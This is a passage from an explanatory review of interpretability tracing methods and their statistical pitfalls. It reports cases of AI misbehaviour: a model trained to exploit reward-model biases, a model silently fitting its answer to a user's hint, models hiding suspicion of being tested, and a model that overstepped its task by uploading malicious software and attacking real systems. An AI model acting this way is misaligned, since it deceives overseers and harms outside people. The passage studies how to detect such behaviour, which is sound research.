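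The objection is weaker against evidence from unmodified runs, such as Haiku's "rabbit" features and Sonnet's "fight". Maar and colleagues also found a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". It tends to be active at the line break after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when there is no rhyme left to plan. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at the line break, which matches the failure of steering there.

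These observations show that the information is present at the right moment. Removing features is a better way to show that the model uses it than adding them. Suppressing "rabbit" did change Haiku's line, but the intervention pushed the features to negative values, which goes further than removing them. Hanna and Ameisen's "accountant" test sets the features to zero instead, but it covers only a very short plan.

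For couplets, the closest equivalent is an experiment in which Maar and colleagues blocked attention to particular tokens in Gemma 3 27B. The model could no longer rhyme well when both the first line's last word and the line break were blocked, but it still could when only one of them was. The line break must therefore have supplied the rhyme when the last word was blocked, without anyone inserting it there, though the model doesn't depend on the line break. Its second lines pointed most strongly to their rhymes when neither was blocked, which suggests that it normally uses both. But like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, one route may matter more when the other is blocked.

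## Has tracing revealed unexpected causes of unwanted behaviour?

Tracing would be most useful for AI safety if it could show why a model flatters, deceives or withholds information when the reason isn't apparent from its answer. Researchers have tried this on models they trained to misbehave and on ordinary models that misbehave in certain contexts.

### Pleasing a biased reward model

A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, as a stand-in for human judgement. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal of exploiting a reward model's flaws. The language model first learned from invented documents about biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate or for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. It then learned from conversations in which an assistant exploited some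 of these biases. After this training, it also exploited others described in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as particular habits.

The researchers found a feature for the biases of reward models that was active surprisingly often. It was active in all 100 dialogues they checked, but in only one of 100 plain texts. The model therefore represented the biases whenever it was acting as the assistant, not just when a recipe or a poem gave it a chance to exploit one.

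Suppressing the feature reduced the share of poems with an added "meta" verse from about 48% to 12%, so the feature contributes a good deal to that habit. When the model added chocolate to a recipe, however, most of the influence in the graph ran along another path. The model may have learned to add chocolate more or less directly, without relying much on its knowledge of reward models.

Unlike the teams in a separate blind audit, Lindsey and colleagues knew the hidden goal before they started. They therefore found an unexpected role for a concept they were looking for, rather than an unexpected motive. Knowing the goal probably also helped them recognise the feature. Someone who knew nothing about the training could easily mistake a feature that is active in every dialogue for a marker of dialogue and leave it out of the diagram.

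### Working backward from a hint

Haiku also misbehaves without special training. In one example, a user asked it to work out 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and said they had got 4 by hand. Haiku can't calculate this cosine without a tool. It wrote that the cosine is 0.8, so the answer is 5 × 0.8 = 4.

In the graph, the "0.8" that Haiku gave for the cosine traces back to the 4 in the user's message. Haiku was about to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 to find a value that would produce the user's answer. The reply shows the multiplication but doesn't mention the division. If the graph is right, a hint of 3 should make the model write 0.6. The cosine (in radians) is actually about 0.755, and five times that is 3.78, which rounds down to 3, so Haiku failed to correct the user's mistake.

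The unreliability of the written steps was not very surprising. Haiku's description of how it adds 36 and 59 didn't match its graph either, and someone could have caught the cosine trick by changing the hint and seeing the answer change to match. The trace also shows how the hint affected the answer. But this is only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often Haiku checks a user's work this way.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

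Haiku's accuracy on two-option questions fell from 100% to 48.1% when an added sentence suggested harmful intentions. Goel and colleagues considered several possible causes. Haiku might have started treating the wrong option as true, a late layer might have reversed a correct choice, or something might have kept the model from selecting the correct option in the first place.

To test the first explanation, the researchers compared how strongly a "correct answer" feature was active on the two options. The harmful sentence weakened this feature, but in 93% of cases it was still stronger on the correct option, so Haiku had usually represented the right answer as correct. The attention heads that normally bring the correct answer forward often attended to the wrong option instead, so the error was present before any late layer could have reversed the choice.

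The remaining explanation was interference with attention. The refusal feature interacted with features that detect harmful phrases, and this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features in one such head. The researchers had expected the refusal feature to act against the "correct answer" features, but that interaction was negligible. They call the feature "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary conversations, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers something safer.

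Haiku's accuracy of 48.1% fits better with muddled attention than with strategic withholding of the answers. With two options, guessing gives 50%, and a model that knew the answers and set out to hide them should be right close to 0% of the time. When attention is muddled, both options receive similar scores, and the wrong one often scores slightly higher.

Steering against "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93%, and it worked equally well when the researchers changed only what some middle-layer heads received at the query position. Suppressing the harm-detecting feature on the correct option didn't reliably help, though strengthening it on the *wrong* option raised accuracy to 81%. Harm detection may be spread over many features and layers, so that suppressing one feature leaves most of it in place. Some of the interaction also comes from parts of the activations that the features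 don't capture.

Goel and colleagues used the same questions to find the refusal feature and to test it, and they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work presented at a lab meeting. Two other cases hint that the result extends beyond those questions. The feature interacts similarly with one for users who list medical symptoms, whom the model usually sends to a doctor, and a request for a fake invoice showed a similar pattern. The base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, gets every question right even with the harmful sentence. It is unclear whether the later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

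### One feature behind two kinds of misbehaviour

The most surprising result comes from OpenAI. A model that learns one narrow bad behaviour, such as giving inaccurate health information, can start misbehaving in many unrelated ways, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Using a sparse autoencoder, OpenAI had already found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o that helped to explain this. It had looked for the features whose activations changed most after the bad training. But those features may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, and the comparison requires a well-behaved version of the same model.

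Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, started from the bad answers instead. They took prompts that a misaligned model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and asked which features made the bad answer more likely. Let $a_t$ be the activation in a middle layer at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the model's loss on the answer, which is low when the model finds that answer likely. The estimated effect of resetting the feature to its average is

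$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

If the activation along a feature's direction is 2 above average and the gradient of the loss along it is −0.5, then $\delta$ is 1. Resetting the feature to its average should therefore raise the loss by about 1, making the answer less likely. The score $\delta$ is high only for a feature that is active on the prompt and makes the answer more likely. It relies on the same straight-line approximation as attribution patching.

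The researchers averaged this score over the prompt and subtracted the score for the good answer. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations $a_t$ are identical and only the gradients differ. With $g'_t$ for the good answer, the difference is

$$-\big((g_t - g'_t) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

The method finds concepts that are already active while the model reads the prompt and that favour the bad answer over the good one. It would miss a variable that first appears while the model is writing. It also can't explain why one attempt went badly and the next went well, because that difference came from random sampling.

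They applied it to 35 pairs of answers from the model trained on inaccurate health information, and to 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they steered with the 100 highest-scoring features one at a time. Compared with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a well-behaved one, more of these features changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

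The same feature ranked first for both models. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and unwanted endorsements by 40%, more than any other feature tested. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. It promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and is most active on heated political writing. This is a fairly strong case of an unexpected variable because, although provocation is a familiar idea, nobody was looking for it or had predicted that it would link these two behaviours.

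The meaning of the link is less certain. Adding the feature shows only that it *can* cause bad answers. Suppressing features in the misaligned models is a better test of whether the models rely on them, and it reduced the bad behaviour for many of the top 100. The grading may also explain part of the 53%. Steering with the feature produced aggressive text, often with violent rhetoric, which the GPT-5 grader would probably have marked as misaligned whatever had produced it. The link may therefore reflect a shared over-the-top style more than a shared motive.

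### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Models sometimes, but not always, mention this suspicion in their written reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety evaluations. Removing these representations could expose malicious behaviour that had been hidden. At least in those cases, the suspicion was an intermediate variable that contributed to the good behaviour.

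The lens also showed "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" in some evaluations where the model's output didn't make them explicit. In a model trained to please biased reward models, it showed "reward" and "bias", and in another trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These last two readouts confirm what the researchers had trained into the models. The researchers hadn't trained in the suspicion of being tested, but it was a well-known possibility, so they discovered only when it occurred and what effect it had.

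In a related experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing them undid most of the improvement, which makes it more plausible that such words can affect what a model does. The lens is still not a reliable alarm, because its standard readout did little better than chance at detecting a model's awareness of being tested.

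Researchers can also find a model's unspoken suspicions without gradients. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

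### After real incidents

Anthropic had unplanned misbehaviour to explain after Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. In the most serious of four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, testers had told Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

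Tracing backward from the decision to upload seems a natural way to investigate whether the model really believed it was in a simulation. But Anthropic mainly looked inside the model with natural language autoencoders and the *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Both describe what an activation contains, but neither traces what influenced an action. The length of the run may partly explain this choice, since an attribution graph covers a single token and the run took nearly 1,900 actions.

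The results were suggestive at best. Mythos 5 explicitly said in 234 actions that its environment was simulated, and for 44 of them the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. In the template lens, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly elevated at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% of positions in similar sentences. When the model answered follow-up questions by insisting that its actions were harmless, the descriptions of about 4% of those answers repeatedly mentioned rationalisation. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the descriptions may only have summarised the text. Autoencoder descriptions can also be made up.

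The investigators learned more by editing the transcript and running the model again. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier. The model's own recent activity evidently helped to keep it going. This is the kind of causal finding that tracing is meant to produce, and it required no access to the model's activations. Anthropic also searched the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

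Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another case, in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in these tests. The institute's researchers later reran the situation in simulation and questioned the model about it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Finding "these people are real" in the model's activations would therefore not show that the model acted on that information.

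### What the laboratories now want from interpretability

Cases like these have changed what the large laboratories want from interpretability research. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measuring progress on practical test tasks. They also use methods from outside mechanistic interpretability and urge other researchers to do the same. Nanda and his co-author Arthur Conmy had earlier helped create two of the standard tracing tools, attribution patching and ACDC.

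Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey says two of its main aims are to catch misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Both have become more urgent because written reasoning reveals less than it did. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring for misaligned thinking has to cover huge amounts of text with little compute, which suits a readout such as the J-lens. A root-cause investigation can take days to examine one decision, so tracing is more practical there.

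Some researchers still want the full explanation. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* supports this goal with evidence from models with very sparse connections, whose circuits are often simple enough to understand completely in a day. It proposes aiming for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, or linking a sparse model to part of an existing one. It also acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in these sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the researchers isolated.

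## How can a traced variable be told from an artefact?

An investigator who traces a harmful answer to a "provocative" feature makes four claims: that the model represents provocation, that this representation affects the answer, that it does so by the traced route, and that "provocative" is the right label. Each claim needs different evidence. The table shows this for the simpler example of Dallas, Texas and Austin.

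| Claim | Evidence for it | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents Texas | A feature for Texas is active on the prompt | The same method finds such features in an untrained network |
| Texas affects the answer | Changing the feature in the original model changes "Austin" | The change was so large that it disrupted something else |
| It works through "say Austin" | Holding "say Austin" fixed removes the effect | The original model takes steps that the graph skips |
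| The feature means Texas | The label predicts which new texts activate it | The feature represents something that usually accompanies Texas |

The route is the hardest to establish because the graph describes the replacement model rather than the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching the original model's outputs can't show which mechanism it uses, since two mechanisms that always give the same output would match equally well. This argument is slightly weaker for transcoders, which have to match the output of every MLP layer and not just the final answer, but different mechanisms can also produce the same layer output. Interventions are more informative because researchers measure their effects in the original model.

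Researchers often make causal claims from such tests without stating their assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten papers and found none with a section on these assumptions. The papers tended to offer good validation scores as causal evidence without explaining why the scores would support a causal claim. Two people checked 30 papers and found a similar pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

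### What an intervention proves

A cross-layer feature is awkward to edit because it writes to many layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, what happens in layer 2 may cause part of what happens in layer 3, so adding the feature's contribution at both layers could count the same effect twice.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance the post-edit value of each MLP output in that range, and hold the outputs at those values. MLP layers after the range respond normally, but attention patterns stay fixed at their original values throughout.

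This method makes some of the graph's predictions come true automatically. In the earlier numerical example, "Texas" had an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to "say Austin", whose total input was 2.0. Changing the activation from 3 to −3 lowers that input by 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, to −0.4, which switches "say Austin" off. The researchers have simply changed the vector that "say Austin" reads by an amount the graph already specifies. Ameisen and colleagues describe such direct effects as "nearly forced" to agree with the graph, and agreement is guaranteed if the range ends at the layer where the second feature reads its input. Changes in later features and in the model's answer are the real test of the graph's predictions.

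A changed answer doesn't prove that the model uses the variable, because the swap may also have changed a hidden copy of the answer. The comparison of depths in Sonnet 4.5 made this unlikely for two-step questions. Other components may also compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, so an unchanged answer doesn't rule a variable out.

The strength of the intervention also matters. Ameisen and colleagues often have to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changes the output too little. In the acronym example, reversing the one feature in the "say _A" group barely affected the logit for "DAG" until they made the intervention five times as strong. When they add a feature that wasn't active on the prompt, they often use an activation well above its usual level. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so a change of normal size moves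 only part of it. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the feature did very little and a large enough push in almost any direction disturbed the model.

Researchers also typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. If a feature had no real effect and ten ranges gave independent random results, the largest would still average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Trying several ranges is still useful, because a range that includes a feature's later steps holds those steps fixed and so hides the feature's effect.

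The graph can also be used to predict where this will happen. The "Analytics" features act mostly through groups in layer 13 and later, so suppressing them should have a steady effect for ranges that end before layer 13 and a shrinking effect for longer ranges. Checking this prediction against the whole curve is a stricter test than reporting only the curve's highest point.

### How closely the graphs match the model

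Case studies can't show how often graphs are right, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn and measured how much the later features changed, relative to their original activations. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings are in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. A feature's total influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edge or its activation did.

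A correlation of 0.72 is encouraging, but the test is fairly lenient. It ignores whether an effect was positive or negative and compares the order of the effects rather than their size. The removals also used constrained patching over three layers, so some direct effects had to agree.

The results are less reassuring when the whole local replacement model is compared with the original. The researchers made the same change in both models at a single token and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This means that about 64% of the squared length of the replacement model's effect lies along the original model's effect, and the other 36% is perpendicular to it.

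The errors then grew from layer to layer. The predicted change was much less accurate in size than in direction, perhaps because the local replacement model holds the normalisation factors fixed. Larger dictionaries reconstruct ordinary activations better, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction and accumulated larger errors in size. Cosine similarities were similar for per-layer transcoders.

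A link between features in nearby layers is fairly trustworthy, but a long chain of links needs its own tests. Ameisen and colleagues say their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level. They usually changed whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the effects, whereas a graph contains a prediction for every pair of features.

Matching outputs don't show that transcoders reach a result by the same steps as the components they replace. Mazur and colleagues replaced 32 MLP blocks in the image generator FLUX.1 with transcoders and got qualitatively the same images. This shows only that small errors hadn't built up enough to change the content of the pictures.

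### The right activations by the wrong route

A cross-layer transcoder can be wrong about a mechanism even if it reproduces every activation perfectly. For example, the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in the per-layer graph but not in the cross-layer one. A cross-layer feature in layer 1 can write directly to all later layers, so it can supply the same activity without any reinforcement. Only an intervention can distinguish the two accounts. Removing Denmark in a middle layer should weaken the later Copenhagen features if the reinforcement is real, but leave them unchanged if everything comes from layer 1.

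*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer compares the pairs:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

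ReLU changes negative numbers to zero, so each pair that differs gives a single 1. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If both pairs differ, the sum is 2 and $i$ is 1. Otherwise $i$ is 0.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table of eight first-layer features. Four each recognise one of the input combinations for which the answer is yes, and the other four detect matching pairs. A graph built from this transcoder would connect the inputs directly to the answer. But in the real network, the second layer needs the first layer's results, and when that link is cut the network no longer gets the answer. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps.

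The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the combined length is √9 = 3. If nine features each write one such vector, their lengths total 9. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature replaces later ones. This error is particularly bad for backward tracing because it removes the intermediate variables that the trace is meant to find.

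Language models show signs of the same problem. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top answer in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of graph can also suggest different explanations. Given the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence, Gemma predicts "sell". The cross-layer graph makes this look like pure memorisation. The per-layer graph also includes features for lists of present-tense verbs, and mild steering against these features made Gemma predict "selling" instead. Steering had a similar effect on an invented licence. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls,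 so they aren't specific to the MIT licence.

This is good evidence that the cross-layer graph left something out, but it is only one example. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain which graph is closer to the truth in Gemma. They suggest penalising the vector for each layer separately, which would remove the discount. A commenter on the forum post about the work had tried something similar on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

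Transcoders can also add variables that the original model doesn't have. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), the original network computes absolute values, using one neuron for positive numbers and another for negative ones in each dimension. A transcoder normally recovers these parts. But when a single input, with three ones followed by zeros, makes up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learns a feature for that exact input. Using one feature instead of three reduces the sparsity penalty, though the original network does nothing special with that input. In a language model, such a feature could be mistaken for evidence that the model had memorised a passage.

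Olah removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match the original network's derivatives. The note is very preliminary, and matching them exactly may not be desirable in models with superposition. But this transcoder covered only a single layer, which shows that per-layer transcoders can learn false features too. These particular errors don't affect activation patching or graphs made of neurons, because both leave the original MLP layers in place.

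### Many circuits for one behaviour

Working directly on the original network doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In that network, they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR correctly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

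They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each one. They counted a match only when swapping activations changed the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total. This result is more worrying for tracing because it shows that even perfect agreement under interventions may not identify a single algorithm.

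Larger networks had more explanations, but networks that had learned several functions at once tended to have fewer. A language model has to fit a huge number of tasks into limited capacity, so it may also have fewer rival explanations. Nobody has shown this, and Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to demonstrate why.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop an unwanted behaviour, but it doesn't help determine which mechanism the model uses, as in the disagreement over whether models plan their rhymes. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out in the small networks, because several were equally simple.

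Circuits for language models also vary with the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled their prompts and used integrated gradients to find a new circuit each time, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both. The average overlap was 0.56, about what two 100-edge circuits would have if they shared 72 edges. Circuits from reworded prompts overlapped more, at 0.80. In one case, changing two settings of the method reduced the overlap to 0.09.

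Some of this instability may be noise from small samples, so it doesn't prove that the different circuits are equally good explanations. The measure also counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core when only minor edges change. The researchers tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and also found that evidence from circuits didn't hold up.

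An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so resampling prompts can cast doubt on the claim that other prompts use the same mechanism, but not directly on the graph itself. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the average effect.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many parts that some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, for which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal matching methods have all produced plausible explanations. In the paper's example, a probe on an untrained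 BERT could predict, to some extent, whether film reviews were positive.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with randomised weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well on standard measures of quality and interpretability as features from trained models. A random network still passes on information about the words in its input, so a feature for a particular word can be genuine without reflecting anything the network has learned.

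This objection applies to nearly all interpretability research, but it is most serious for probes and unsupervised search, which don't test whether a variable affects an output. Tracing usually does test this, and its main statistical weakness is that a large network may contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the same behaviour. To address these problems, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that methods that only predict or describe allow fewer kinds of explanation, and that causal methods use more varied and precise interventions.

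A fully random network is a useful check on a method but a poor control for a particular trace, because it doesn't output "Austin". Milder controls include randomising only one block of the trained network or applying a random rotation to the activations at one layer. Several of these take at most one forward pass.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, in answer to researchers who say better methods will solve these problems, that many of the improvements so far have themselves been statistical controls. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them. The exemption covers much of the work done with attribution graphs, since Ameisen and colleagues use them mainly to generate hypotheses, but it doesn't cover a traced variable reported as an established finding.

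### Labels that are wrong even for addition

People mislabel features even for addition, where they can check every case. In one example, the "6 + 9" feature was mistaken for a "sum ends in 5" feature. Removing the feature on the prompt 36 + 59 can't show which label is right, because the feature would be active there under either one. Checking it on the grid of 10,000 sums settles the question, since a feature for all sums ending in 5 would also be active on 7 + 8.

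Ameisen and colleagues made other mistakes when they relied on examples from ordinary text. They had trouble distinguishing features for rough sizes at different scales, and distinguishing a feature that responds to only a few numbers from one that merely seems to because those numbers are common in the data. They expect labels for dozens of shades of refusal to be much less reliable, and nobody can draw up a complete grid of possible requests.

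Labels for groups of features can hide further errors. In a graph about Michael Jordan's sport, the Jordan group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The researchers kept it because it was also active on his name. These problems affect any method in which someone reads examples and then names a feature, including unsupervised search.

### A sequence of tests

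These problems suggest an order in which to test a traced variable. The "provocative" feature is a useful example because it may change only the model's tone.

1. Fix the label before intervening. Write down which texts should activate the feature, including near misses such as calm political writing and angry writing about sport. Then check the label on texts that nobody used to choose it.

2. Predict the results. State which outputs and later features should change, in which direction, and what should stay the same. If the feature causes bad advice as well as a heated tone, suppressing it should also reduce bad advice in calmly worded answers.

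3. Intervene in the original model. Try setting the feature to zero, or to its value on another prompt, before trying anything stronger. Choose the layers in advance or report the results for all of them, and measure the effects beyond the edited layers. To test the route, repeat the intervention with the next step held fixed. If the edit uses a sparse autoencoder, also encode and decode the activation without changing any feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this as its baseline, so that reconstruction errors don't look like effects of the intervention.

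4. Compare the result with other directions. Random directions of the same length show whether any push of that size would do the same, but they are a weak control because many of them lie in dimensions that the model hardly uses. A stronger control is a set of other features from the same layer that are about as active on the prompt. Give them the same choice of layers and strengths. If the traced feature is no different from 20 such controls, it has only a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of having the largest effect.

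5. Repeat the test on fresh prompts. Choose them before seeing any results, include rewordings of the original, and report the failures. If the effect appears on only a few of the new prompts, the variable may still explain the original answer, but it isn't a general mechanism.

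## What does tracing miss that unsupervised search finds, and the reverse?

Most backward tracing already depends on unsupervised search, because an attribution graph can show only variables for which a transcoder has learned a feature. Patching attention heads doesn't require learned features, but it finds heads without identifying what they do. The same is true of tracing neurons, as Arora and colleagues do.

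Even with the same dictionary, tracing and unsupervised search can find different features. In the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited reward models, a feature for the biases of reward models was active in every dialogue the researchers checked. A trace from an answer that the feature didn't affect would leave it out. A list of the features active in all dialogues would include it, regardless of its effect on any particular answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest checking such features to audit a model's most ingrained traits.

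### Features that matter by being inactive

A standard attribution graph shows only active features, but sometimes a model gives an answer because a feature is switched off. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they studied how Haiku avoids making up facts. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied with an apology that it could find no record of such a person. In the graph, a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever the model replies to a user, outweighed other features that push the model to name a sport.

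When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were now weaker or inactive, because features for familiar people and known answers suppressed them. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the dialogue format and −4 from a "known answer" feature. Its total input is −1, so it stays off and every edge out of it is zero. An ordinary trace back from "Basketball" therefore never reaches it.

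The researchers found the suppression by comparing the two prompts and keeping features that were active on either one. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing those features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But the account is probably incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku refuse to answer about Jordan, and the successful interventions were much stronger than the features' normal activations.

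Features for familiar names and known answers help to explain a real mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of these features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Recognising the name had apparently suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model didn't know the answer.

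Comparing prompts, like activation patching, requires someone to guess which contrast will be informative. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features and looking for inactive ones that then switch on. This would need no second prompt, but removing one feature at a time would miss any feature suppressed by two others when either is enough to keep it off.

It is harder still to conclude that a model did *not* represent something. In one test, a user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and began to answer before it stopped itself. In the graph, features for the separate letters each contributed to the output, but nothing combined them into the idea of a bomb, which would explain why the model didn't refuse at once. This explanation is plausible, but a missing feature is weaker evidence than an active one, because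 the model may represent an idea that the dictionary has no feature for.

### How many traces would it take?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method failed completely on the scrambled request for malware, where error nodes dominated the graph. It failed only partly on a medical example, in which a patient had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The graph linked the symptoms to heart failure, but it also contained features for a different heart condition, which received only weak input from the symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

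This success rate matters most when nobody knows which prompts to trace. Suppose a variable affects the output on 1 prompt in 1,000, and a researcher traces 100 prompts chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them involves the variable is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

If only a quarter of the traces are readable, the chance per trace falls to 0.00025 and the total chance to about 2.5%. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 traces if all were readable and about 12,000 if a quarter were. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. At ten minutes each, 12,000 traces would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, not counting any testing.

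Even this may be optimistic, because it assumes that traces involving the variable are as readable as any others. Rare behaviour may well occur on unusual prompts, where transcoders do worst. But few researchers would choose prompts at random. Someone who has already seen a bad answer can start from a prompt where the variable matters, and may then have close to a one-in-four chance of finding it on the first trace. Tracing is therefore much better suited to explaining a known behaviour than to discovering an unknown one.

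For the same reason, a tracing audit that finds nothing is only slightly reassuring, as Lindsey and colleagues say of their own method. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden aim, and an audit would detect such an aim 25% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.075 / 0.975, or 7.7%.

### Searching a dictionary

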